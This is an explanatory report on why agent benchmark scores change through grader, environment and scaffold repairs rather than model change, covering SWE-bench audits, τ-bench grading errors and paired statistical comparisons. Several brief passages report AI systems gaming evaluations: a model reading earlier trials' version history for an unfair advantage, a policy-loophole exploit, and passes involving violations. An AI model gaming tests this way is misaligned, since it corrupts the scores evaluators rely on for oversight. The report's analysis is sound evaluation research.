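# Telling grader and environment repairs from model change in agent benchmark scores

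## What goes into an agent benchmark score

An agent benchmark is a set of test tasks for AI systems that run code, call tools and change records rather than only answer questions. One such benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably have concluded that the model had improved. The parts of a test that can produce such a jump are all ordinary, and we can see them by following a single attempt at a single task.

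### One attempt, from task to score

In the airline part of the benchmark τ-bench (also written TAU-bench), an AI system handles flight reservations for a simulated customer. For example, a customer might have bought a basic-economy ticket to Chicago this morning and now want to fly to Detroit on the same day instead. The airline's rules forbid changes to basic-economy tickets but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the system should cancel the ticket and book a new one.

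The customer's problem is a *task*, a single test item with instructions, a starting state (here, a database that holds the Chicago reservation) and criteria for success. One attempt at a task is a *trial*. A model's output varies from trial to trial, so evaluators often run several trials of each task, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends.

The *evaluation harness* is the software that starts each trial, records it, has it graded and adds up the results. To set up a trial, it loads a clean copy of the database, makes the booking tools available and starts a second language model to play the customer. Together these make up the *environment*, meaning whatever the system under test acts on. In a coding benchmark, the environment would be files and containers (sealed-off virtual workspaces), along with limits on memory and time. The copy has to be clean because leftovers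 from earlier trials can raise scores as well as lower them. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw its own model gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The *scaffold* is the software that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model sees at each step) and determines when it stops. In this example, the scaffold sends the model the airline's rules, a list of available tools and the customer's first message. The model replies with a message to the customer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model, the scaffold, the settings and the service that runs the model together make up the *agent*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines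 an agent more narrowly, as a model and a scaffold, but this leaves out the service, which can also affect the score.

The word "harness" on its own can mean either the scaffold under test or the software that runs the test. *Work Agents* (2026) uses "agent harness" for what this report calls the scaffold and "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the test. *AgentCompass* (2026), which describes a software framework for running such tests, calls the scaffold just the "harness". The word came from software testing, where it meant the scripts and infrastructure that run the tests, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that the coding benchmark SWE-bench still uses it for its task executor.

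In the airline example, the agent looks up the reservation, cancels it and books the Detroit flight, changing the database through tool calls. The evaluation harness keeps a *transcript*, the full record of messages, tool calls and their results. The transcript and the final state of the environment can disagree. In Anthropic's illustration, the agent writes "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no such booking. The test checks the database, which is what an airline would care about.

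A τ-bench trial ends when the agent uses a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The *grader* then runs. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial passed. For the airline task, it is code that uses a *reference solution*, a known correct solution that the grader should pass. Here that would be two tool calls, one to cancel and one to book. The grader records the database's final state, resets the data, runs the reference calls and compares the two end states. It also checks the agent's messages for any information the customer should have received. If everything matches, the trial passes.

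Some benchmarks put the pieces together differently. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, splits a trial into separate load, start and evaluate phases and keeps the task, agent and environment separate so that evaluators can swap any of them. *AgentCompass* lets a benchmark choose whether its grader works in memory, in the workspace the agent used, or in a fresh environment, for instance by applying the agent's code changes to an untouched copy of the software. This choice matters because a grader in a used workspace inherits whatever the agent did there.

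Finally the evaluation harness stores the verdict as a 1 or a 0 and averages. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks, so an agent that passes 20 of them in one run scores 40%. The usual name for this figure is *pass@1*: the probability that the agent solves a task in a single attempt. With N tasks and m trials of each, where task i passes c_i times, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/N) × (c_1/m + c_2/m + … + c_N/m).

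Most papers set m to 1 and report the result. Other ways of averaging the same trials can give very different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one coding agent ten times over a benchmark and got a pass@1 of 34.4%. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts (pass@5) was 52.9%, and the estimated chance of five successes in five attempts (pass^5) was 15.5%. Anyone comparing two scores therefore has to check first that they are the same statistic.

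A score comparison also has to specify whether the difference is absolute or relative. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. On a 50-task benchmark, each task is worth 2 percentage points, so five verdicts changing from fail to pass are enough to produce that rise.

### What a question-answering test does without

A question-answering test has far fewer parts than an agent benchmark. Liu (2026) writes in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that such a test compares a string with a reference once, in one function, and that the grading code rarely depends on anything the model did before it answered. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each, needs little more than a prompt template and a rule for extracting the chosen letter from the reply.

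In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that they used different prompt wordings and default temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but this difference is not statistically significant with so few questions.

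Agent tests add two complications, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Somebody has to build an environment and tools as well as write a question, and the outcome is unstructured, such as a changed database or an edited program, so there is no single string to match. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the agent's input includes the tools and the starting state of the environment, so a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software rather than a lack of capability. The paper describes the whole pipeline as an instrument. This report uses *instrument* to mean everything that produces the score apart from the agent: tasks, environment, grader and evaluation harness.

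At the airline desk, several things can now go wrong that could not go wrong with a string comparison.

The environment can fail. A booking tool may time out, or many trials sharing a machine may fail together because it runs short of memory. The simulated customer is also a language model, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of that model can affect the score considerably. Sometimes part of a benchmark will not run at all. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI evaluated two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software bugs, because of infrastructure problems.

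The grader may never run. If a scaffold closes its conversations in a way the benchmark's designers did not foresee, the trial may never formally end, and the evaluation harness will usually record the missing verdict as a failure. The *graded fraction* is the share of trials that reached the grader. Liu argues that leaderboards should print it beside every score, since a recorded zero looks the same whether the agent failed or the grader never ran.

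The grader may also add its own actions to the agent's record. In τ-bench, the environment keeps a list of every action carried out in it, and the grader replays the reference solution in that same environment, so the reference calls are added to the same list. Liu compared the agents' own tool calls with the archived lists on a public leaderboard and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. The added actions did not affect the verdicts, but they would badly mislead anyone who read the records to find out why an agent passed.

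A grader that works as designed can still be wrong, in either direction. A *false pass* is an incorrect attempt that the evaluation harness records as passed. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. The customer asks for a change that the rules forbid, and the correct response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks this way, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

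A *false failure* is the opposite case, a correct attempt recorded as failed. It can be hard to decide whether an attempt was correct. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned for. The grader failed the attempt. Anthropic regards the solution as the better one, and the customer would probably agree, but an airline that had meant to close the loophole might not. The benchmark's designers have to decide whether the task was meant to serve the customer or the airline before anyone can say whether the failure was false.

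### Four reasons a score can move

A change in a score has four broad explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

A score may differ because the instrument has changed, for example because somebody rewrote an ambiguous instruction, updated a container or loosened a grading rule. Such a correction is a *repair*, whether or not it changes any score. An evaluator can apply a repair to an agent that has already taken the test in two ways. To *re-grade* is to score the stored trials again with the changed grader, without running the agent. Liu did this with four older files of airline trials after τ²-bench had revised the success criteria of 14 of its 50 airline tasks. Of 800 verdicts, 77 changed, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass, and the models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points. A re-grade works only if the repair changes nothing the agent saw. If the new version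 gives the customer different instructions, the old transcripts cannot show how the agent would have responded to them, and the evaluator has to *re-run* the tasks by having the agent attempt them again. A *bridge run* tests the same agent on both the old and the new instrument to measure the effect of the change.

The scaffold or the service may have changed while the model stayed the same. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Services also differ, even when they are advertised as running the same model. In Epoch AI's tests, some providers cut replies short or refused requests because of rate limits, and one ignored the setting that controls how long the model reasons. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own API and a standard one. MiniMax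 has an interest in customers using its API, so the figure deserves some caution, though its direction fits what Epoch AI saw elsewhere. Service errors can also involve both the agent and the evaluation. A refused request is a fault in the agent as defined here, but the evaluation harness sets the rule that scores it as zero, and another evaluator might have retried the request.

A score may change because the model changed, which is the explanation most readers assume. This effect is hard to isolate because developers increasingly release their own scaffolds, possibly with models tuned to fit them, so a new model and a new scaffold often arrive together. Settings such as temperature can also affect the comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of it with extra training for coding, on the same benchmark with the same scaffold.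 Averaged over ten runs, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9% at the temperatures each model's developers suggest. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview scored lower, with 19.2% against 22.3%, also averaged over ten runs. Whether the extra training helped therefore depended on temperature, which many score tables do not report.

A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. The same study ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so chance alone could produce an improvement from 31% to 33% between single runs. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness, because the software that serves models gives slightly different results depending on hardware and workload, and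 because tools and timing vary. Transcripts of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their length, and small differences then grew into different approaches to the problem.

Scores on small benchmarks vary more from run to run. The standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so an agent whose score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs on 500 tasks would have one of nearly 5 points on 50 airline tasks, if its trials were about as unpredictable there. This estimate is too low when trials share a machine and fail together, because the square-root rule assumes that trials are independent.

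## How a repair moves scores when the model has not changed

The effect of a repair is easier to predict than random variation, because it depends on how often the grader was wrong and how good the agent already was. The same repair can add 4 points to a weak agent's score and 18 to a strong agent's.

### The arithmetic of grading errors

Suppose that an agent solves the task in a share p of its trials. The grader fails a share b of these correct attempts (the false-failure rate) and passes a share a of the incorrect ones (the false-pass rate). The recorded passes are then the correct attempts that the grader accepted, p(1 − b), plus the incorrect attempts that it accepted, (1 − p)a. The recorded score is

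s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

A repair that removes every false failure sets b to 0 and adds bp to the score. A repair that removes every false pass sets a to 0 and subtracts a(1 − p). Strong agents gain most from the removal of false failures, because they make more correct attempts for the grader to get wrong. Weak agents lose most from the removal of false passes, because they make more incorrect ones. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the scores of two agents would move like this:

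| True success rate | Recorded score | After removing false failures | After removing false passes | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 28% (+4) | 16% (−8) | 20% (−4) |
| 90% | 73% | 91% (+18) | 72% (−1) | 90% (+17) |

After both repairs, the weak agent's score fell 4 points and the strong agent's rose 17. Someone unaware of the repairs might well conclude that one developer had damaged its model and the other had improved it. The two kinds of error cancel when p = a/(a + b), which is one third here. An agent at that level would have the same score after both repairs, even though about 13% of its verdicts would change.

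### When errors can reverse the order of two agents

Collecting the terms in p gives s = a + p(1 − a − b). If two agents face the same error rates, the gap between their recorded scores is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). In the table, a true gap of 70 points appears as 49. Equal error rates make agents look closer than they are and make the difference between them harder to distinguish from chance, but they cannot reverse the order while a + b is below 1. At a + b = 1, the grader passes correct and incorrect attempts equally often, so its verdicts give no information about which attempts are correct.

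Grader errors can reverse the ranking of two agents only if the error rates differ between them, but the difference can be small. For example, suppose one agent truly succeeds 80% of the time and another 78%, and the grader passes no failed attempts. If the grader fails 10% of the better agent's correct attempts and 5% of the other's, the recorded scores are 72.0% and 74.1%, which puts the better agent second.

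Scaffolds can cause such a difference. In the airline benchmark, Liu found that 98% of one scaffold's trials reached the grader and only 51% of another's did. A model's conduct can also cause one. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) puts the share of passes that involved a violation at 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though on different sets of tasks.

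False-failure rates can also differ between agents when the grader gives every agent the same verdict for the same work. Suppose two of ten tasks have tests that reject every correct solution. Agent A solves six tasks, including those two, and agent B solves five of the other eight. The grader records four passes for A and five for B. A's false-failure rate is one third and B's is zero, because only A solved the tasks with bad tests.

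### Impossible tasks and the ceiling they set

If the grader fails every attempt at a share k of the tasks, no agent can score above 1 − k. For example, if k is 30%, a perfect agent scores 70%. As agents approach this ceiling, their scores flatten, much as they would if the models had stopped improving. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

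Correcting the grader helps only if the task can be done. If a task depends on a download that no longer exists, maintainers usually remove the task, which changes the score without changing any verdicts. If an agent has passed 20 of 50 tasks and the maintainers remove five that it failed, its score rises from 40% to 44.4%.

### Why grading errors surface late

A benchmark can run for a year or more before anyone notices that its grader rejects good work. The formula suggests this is because false failures are hard to spot among a weak agent's many real ones. Suppose again that b = 0.2, and ignore false passes. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has a recorded failure rate of 84%, of which 4 points are false failures, so a person reading its failed trials would find one false failure in every 21. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a recorded failure rate of 28%, of which 18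 points are false failures, so the same reader would find that nearly two in three were false.

Strong agents also find solutions that the grader's writers did not expect. When the maintainers of CORE-Bench built it, the top accuracy was around 20%. They wrote in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that a much stronger agent often used a correct technique they had not anticipated, and their grader marked it wrong.

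People tend to blame the model at first for errors caused by the grader. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, lists 28 defects in its own grading code, 24 of which caused false failures and two of which caused false passes. The researchers had initially blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

False passes follow the opposite pattern if the false-pass rate stays fixed. With a = 0.1 and no false failures, they make up 29% of the weak agent's recorded passes and about 1% of the strong agent's. But the rate may be higher for a strong agent, because its mistakes may be subtler and so more likely to get past the tests.

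### False failures in SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that the developers of open-source Python programs have already fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The grader runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that the patch has broken nothing else. The agent never sees the tests and must pass all of them. Since the developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, a test can easily depend on a detail of the fix that is missing from the bug report.

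OpenAI had already tried to filter out such tasks. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and 500 of these became SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

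In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, a program that draws diagrams of code has to be changed to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem without using that name fails with an import error. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

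The 59.4% figure is a share of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited because a model kept failing them, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. The audit did not cover the 362 problems outside that selection.

A flawed test causes a false failure only when it rejects a correct attempt. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers, the developers in charge of the software, reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 bug reports. They found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one of the 27. This can be consistent with OpenAI's result, because an agent can write a bad patch for a badly tested task. METR's check was also small, and the maintainers were judging whether they would merge the patch into their project, which is a stricter standard than correctness.

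OpenAI's audit led it to recommend SWE-bench Pro instead, but later the same year its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the benchmark's 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

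Agents must be passing some of the broken tasks, because the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and no agent could score much above 70% if all of these tasks were impossible. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass as well as tasks that are too hard. The most common fault in 4.1% of tasks, according to the AI-assisted review, or in 9.4%, according to the engineers, was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

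Models can also get past a ceiling by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter, edit_only, that the task description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a comment that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which OpenAI took as a sign that the release notes had been in its training data. The 82 flagged problems therefore do not set a firm ceiling of 83.6%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the top agents on SWE-bench Verified all fail the same 51 of the 500 tasks, so at most 51 can be strictly impossible for that group.

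VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve estimated both error rates for SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. If those rates held for every agent and task, a perfect agent would score 76%. The best models have already scored higher, so the rates cannot be right for the strongest agents on the whole benchmark. Datacurve was also promoting a competing benchmark, for which it reported error rates close to zero.

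### False passes in SWE-bench

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for the opposite error, faulty patches that had passed. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran each test on two versions of the program, one with the developers' own patch and one with an agent's patch that had already passed. If the two behaved differently, two of the researchers examined the case by hand. One bug report asked for a curve-fitting function to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test covered only gaps in both inputs at once, so it missed that an agent's patch crashed when just one input had a gap.

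The researchers also found faults in the parser, the part of the grader that reads test results from a log. It could not parse results that ran over two lines, and it sometimes misread a comment as a test name. Correcting the parser alone exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of 300 tasks. Adding the new tests brought the totals to 169 and 176, or 345 combined.

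These corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite. On Verified, the first-place agent lost seven passes and the runner-up lost three, which turned scores of 55.0% and 54.2% into a tie at 53.6%. No Verified score fell by more than 1.6 points, so the new ranks came from small changes among agents whose scores were already close.

Later work suggests that *UTBoost* found only a fraction of the false passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. They then had a language model write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. They ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the average score fell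 by 14.56 points. On the same patches, the *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 and lowered the average by 0.70 points.

The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. If the new tests are right and the old ones never failed a correct patch, the agent actually failed 37.8% of its trials, and the old tests wrongly passed 16.6% of all trials. The false-pass rate is then 0.44 (16.6/37.8), far above the 0.1 in the worked example, so stricter tests can lower even a strong agent's score substantially.

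The new tests may be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found that in 53 of them the strengthened tests depended on details of the developers' own patch. They corrected these before reporting the final figures, but other cases remain debatable. In the paper's main example, a patch passes a database password to another program without converting it to text. The original test tried only text passwords. The new one also tries numbers, and 25 patches fail it. The researchers count these as wrong because the other program accepts only text. An engineer with only the bug report might reasonably have assumed that passwords are text, and could object that the new test checks something nobody asked for, a fault OpenAI found in 18.8% of the problems it audited.

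### Whether these errors spoil the rankings

Both papers on false passes present the changed ranks as evidence that weak tests distort the leaderboard. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested this interpretation on the top 30 agents of SWE-bench Verified, using the corrected verdicts from *SWE-ABS*. The strengthened tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, with a median of 17.7%. These rates differed too much between agents to be sampling noise, so the condition for a reversal holds. Neighbouring agents are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, and the correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied.

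The researchers then deleted the same share of passes, about a sixth, at random. This also reversed about 8 pairs, with 95% of the random deletions reversing between 4 and 11. A correction that revealed the true order of neighbours should have had a different effect from random deletion, but on this measure it did not. Even before the correction, the benchmark could not statistically separate any two agents in the top ten. It can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more, and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4. An agent that moves from first to fifth after a repair may have been one of several that the benchmark could not rank before the repair.

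Dong and colleagues sorted agents into tiers, with the top tier containing every agent that the benchmark could not separate from the leader. Correcting the verdicts reduced the top tier from 23 of the 30 agents to five. Better tests therefore helped separate a leading group from the rest, but they could not put agents with neighbouring ranks in order, and the 18 agents that dropped out of the top tier remained almost entirely tied with one another.

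These results assume the strengthened tests are correct, so the doubts about those tests apply here too. Nobody had published false-failure rates for individual agents, so the researchers simulated them. When all agents shared the same rate, anywhere from 5% to 25%, no two agents next to each other in the ranking became distinguishable. Letting the rate vary by agent made a neighbouring pair distinguishable in at most 9% of simulated runs. The evidence that false failures distorted the order of neighbouring agents is therefore also weak, though this conclusion rests on simulation.

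### What happens when an audit covers only one side

An audit that examines only failed trials can turn failures into passes, so it can only raise the score. If it catches every false failure, the new score is p + a(1 − p), which exceeds the true rate by the share of trials that are false passes. In the table above, such an audit moves the weak agent's score from 24% to 28%, further from its true rate of 20%. It moves the strong agent's score from 73% to 91%, close to its true rate of 90%.

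OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this one-sided design because it started from problems that a model often failed. It could show that the benchmark understated what models can do on those problems, but it could not estimate how many recorded passes were wrong. *SWE-ABS* and *UTBoost* re-tested only patches that had passed, so their corrections could only lower scores. The audit and the two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether SWE-bench Verified scores are too low or too high, but both conclusions can be correct for the trials examined.

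METR also mainly checked patches that the grader had passed. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and for the main analysis METR assumed that any patch the grader had failed would also fail review. Scores were about 24 points lower on average. The maintainers could reject a working patch for poor style, so this drop does not measure false passes. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that had been merged years earlier, and METR scaled the results to allow for this. It got similar results when it repeated the analysis with the false-failure rate from its small check of patches the grader had failed.

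The bias is greater when an audit covers only one agent. Suppose two agents each have a true success rate of 80% and the grader wrongly fails 10% of each agent's correct attempts, so both score 72%. The developer of one agent reads its failed attempts, finds the ones that were correct, and reports a corrected score of 80%. That agent now leads by 8 points, even though every correction was justified.

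A repair that only turns failures into passes can change the order of agents even when it is applied to all of them, because each agent's score rises in proportion to how many of its successes were wrongly marked as failures. When Liu re-graded the banking tasks of τ²-bench after a correction of this kind, 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings on the leaderboard reversed.

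## Deciding what to examine first

When a score changes, the records of the two runs are a better place to start than the most recent change, which is often the model. Evaluators usually suspect that change, but reading the records takes little effort and can rule out several explanations before anyone pays for another run.

### List what differed between the two scores

Two runs of one benchmark can differ in any of the following ways. The evaluator should write down both values for every row.

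| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version or date, not only the product name |
| Scaffold | Its version, tools, built-in instructions and step limit |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, context limit, and which service ran the model |
| Task set | Which tasks ran, and which ones somebody removed or reworded |
| Grader version | The grading code, the success criteria and any model used as a judge |
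| Environment image | The container build, installed packages and the model that plays the user |
| Resource limits | Memory, processor share and time allowed per trial |
| Number of trials | Trials per task, and the statistic computed from them |
| Rule for errors and missing trials | Whether the evaluator repeats them, leaves them out or scores them as zero |

An entry that nobody can fill in should count as a possible difference. Liu points out that a leaderboard can show a model submitted in February next to one submitted in July as if the same code had graded both, when it may not have.

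Often more than one row differs. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench jumped after evaluators fixed grading bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Readers can't tell from the before and after scores alone how much each change contributed.

The rule for errors is the easiest row to overlook. Liu cites an audit of 50 code repositories for agent research, none of which reported failed or skipped runs. The rules also vary widely. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, discards any attempt interrupted by a timeout or crash and reruns the task until an attempt finishes cleanly. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, leaves interrupted trials out of the score. Of its 1,345 trials, 36 stopped before grading, 34 because of faults such as start-up errors and lost model sessions, and two because the model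 refused to continue. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can control their own running time, gives a zero to runs that left nothing to grade, which happened in 56 of its 1,991 runs.

Suppose 100 trials produce 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 crashes. The score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 66.7% if the evaluator leaves them out. Repeating the crashed trials would also give about 66.7% if they then passed as often as the others. If the evaluator also repeats trials that time out, slow agents benefit because they get another chance whenever they run out of time.

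### Check whether chance could explain the difference

The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of an unchanged agent comes from 60,000 trials, which Bjarnason and colleagues also used to work out how many runs a comparison needs. Across their agents, the standard deviation between runs had a median of 1.5 points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs two runs of each agent to detect a true difference of 5 points, nine runs to detect 2 points and 36 runs to detect 1 point. These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses an approximation that gives the same answers:

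runs per agent = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)².

Evaluators often have only one or two runs, but they can still get more out of them by comparing the scores task by task. For each task, subtract the old pass rate from the new one. The average of these differences is the change in the score. Its standard error is

SE = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the per-task differences and n is the number of tasks. The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus about two standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models have answered the same questions. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for another, and the subtraction removes this shared difficulty. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of scores have equal variances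 and a correlation of 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice, on the grounds that pairing needs no extra data.

Suppose an agent's score rises from 60% to 64% on a benchmark with 89 tasks, the size of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each score comes from five trials per task, and the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the change is 0.30/√89, or 3.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±6.3 points. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 10.3, so it is unclear from these results whether the agent improved.

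That interval treats the 89 tasks as a random sample, so it applies to whether the agent would also do better on other tasks of the same kind. Someone looking for the cause of a changed score often needs to know only whether anything changed on these 89 tasks, and for that, only the variation between trials of the same task matters. The total variance of the differences is 0.09 (0.30 squared). If 0.04 of this comes from variation between trials, the interval for the narrower question is about ±4.2 points with five trials per task and ±2.9 with ten. Extra trials narrow the general interval less. Even an unlimited number would leave it at ±4.7 points, too wide to resolve a 4-point rise without more tasks.

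Counting every trial as an independent observation gives the wrong answer to both questions. On the narrow question, it overestimates the noise. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each. It solved 103 of 512 trials in one session and 97 in the other. The variation within tasks implied a standard deviation of 1.01 percentage points for a session's score, while the formula for independent trials gave 1.75. The formula's estimate was higher because it does not account for most tasks having very predictable results.

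Treating trials as independent when they aren't can make results look too certain. An informal analysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard found that doing this with its 52,104 trials would make the uncertainty intervals about half as wide as they should be. With the wider intervals, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents were too small to distinguish from chance.

A benchmark with fewer tasks can distinguish agents only when the gaps between their scores are very large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make 32 programs run faster, reports paired intervals from one run per agent. Claude Opus 5.5, in second place, led GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.2 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 18.2. Below the top two, no two agents adjacent in the ranking could be distinguished. The intervals cover only variation across tasks, and including variation between repeated runs would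 make them wider.

When an evaluator re-grades stored trials with a grader that is ordinary code, the agent's work stays the same, so every changed verdict comes from the change to the grader. A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same work, so an evaluator would have to measure that variation separately.

### Tabulate which tasks changed

Some tasks may have really changed even when the interval for the score difference includes zero. Suppose three of the 89 tasks go from no passes in five trials to five passes in five, and every other task keeps its old pass rate. The score rises by 3.4 points, with an interval of ±3.8 points if the 89 tasks are treated as a sample of tasks in general. But chance is a very poor explanation for the change in those three tasks, because even a task with a 50% pass rate would go from five failures to five passes only about 0.1%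 of the time.

The evaluator should match tasks by name across runs, then list those that went from fail to pass and those that went from pass to fail. Tasks that appear in only one run belong in a separate list. It also helps to record "no verdict" as a third result, because trials that never reached the grader are otherwise counted as failures.

The same net change can hide very different patterns. Both of these cases raise the score by four tasks out of 89, or 4.5 points, with one trial per task:

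| | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Chance of a split at least this uneven if both directions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 4 | 0 | 13% |
| Case B | 12 | 8 | 50% |

Case B could result from simply running the agent again. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two trials disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for a task it passes half the time and 18% for a task it passes nine times in ten. Case A looks more like the repair of a few tasks, but the count alone is weak evidence. With one trial per task, even if all the changes go the same way, there must be at least six for the split to be significant at the 5% level.

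*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey that also compares command-line agents, counts the tasks that only one of two systems solved and tests the split in this way. None of its six comparisons between two variants of a model showed a significant difference. Its comparisons of three agent systems running the same model showed significant differences in all four combinations of benchmark and model. Because it made many comparisons, it applied a stricter threshold to each. Evaluators who compare many pairs should do the same, since about one in 20 comparisons of identical agents would otherwise look significant.

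When each task is run several times, the entries in the table become pass rates. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) averages three trials of each task, so each task scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, then subtracts one configuration's rates from the other's. The sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of trials.

A table of changed verdicts is hard to interpret without knowing how many would change if the same setup were re-run. In an earlier study of coding agents, Liu and a co-author found that switching scaffolds changed as many verdicts as re-running the same scaffold. If a repeat of the old run was stored, the evaluator should first make the same table for the old run and its repeat.

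### Match the pattern to a suspect

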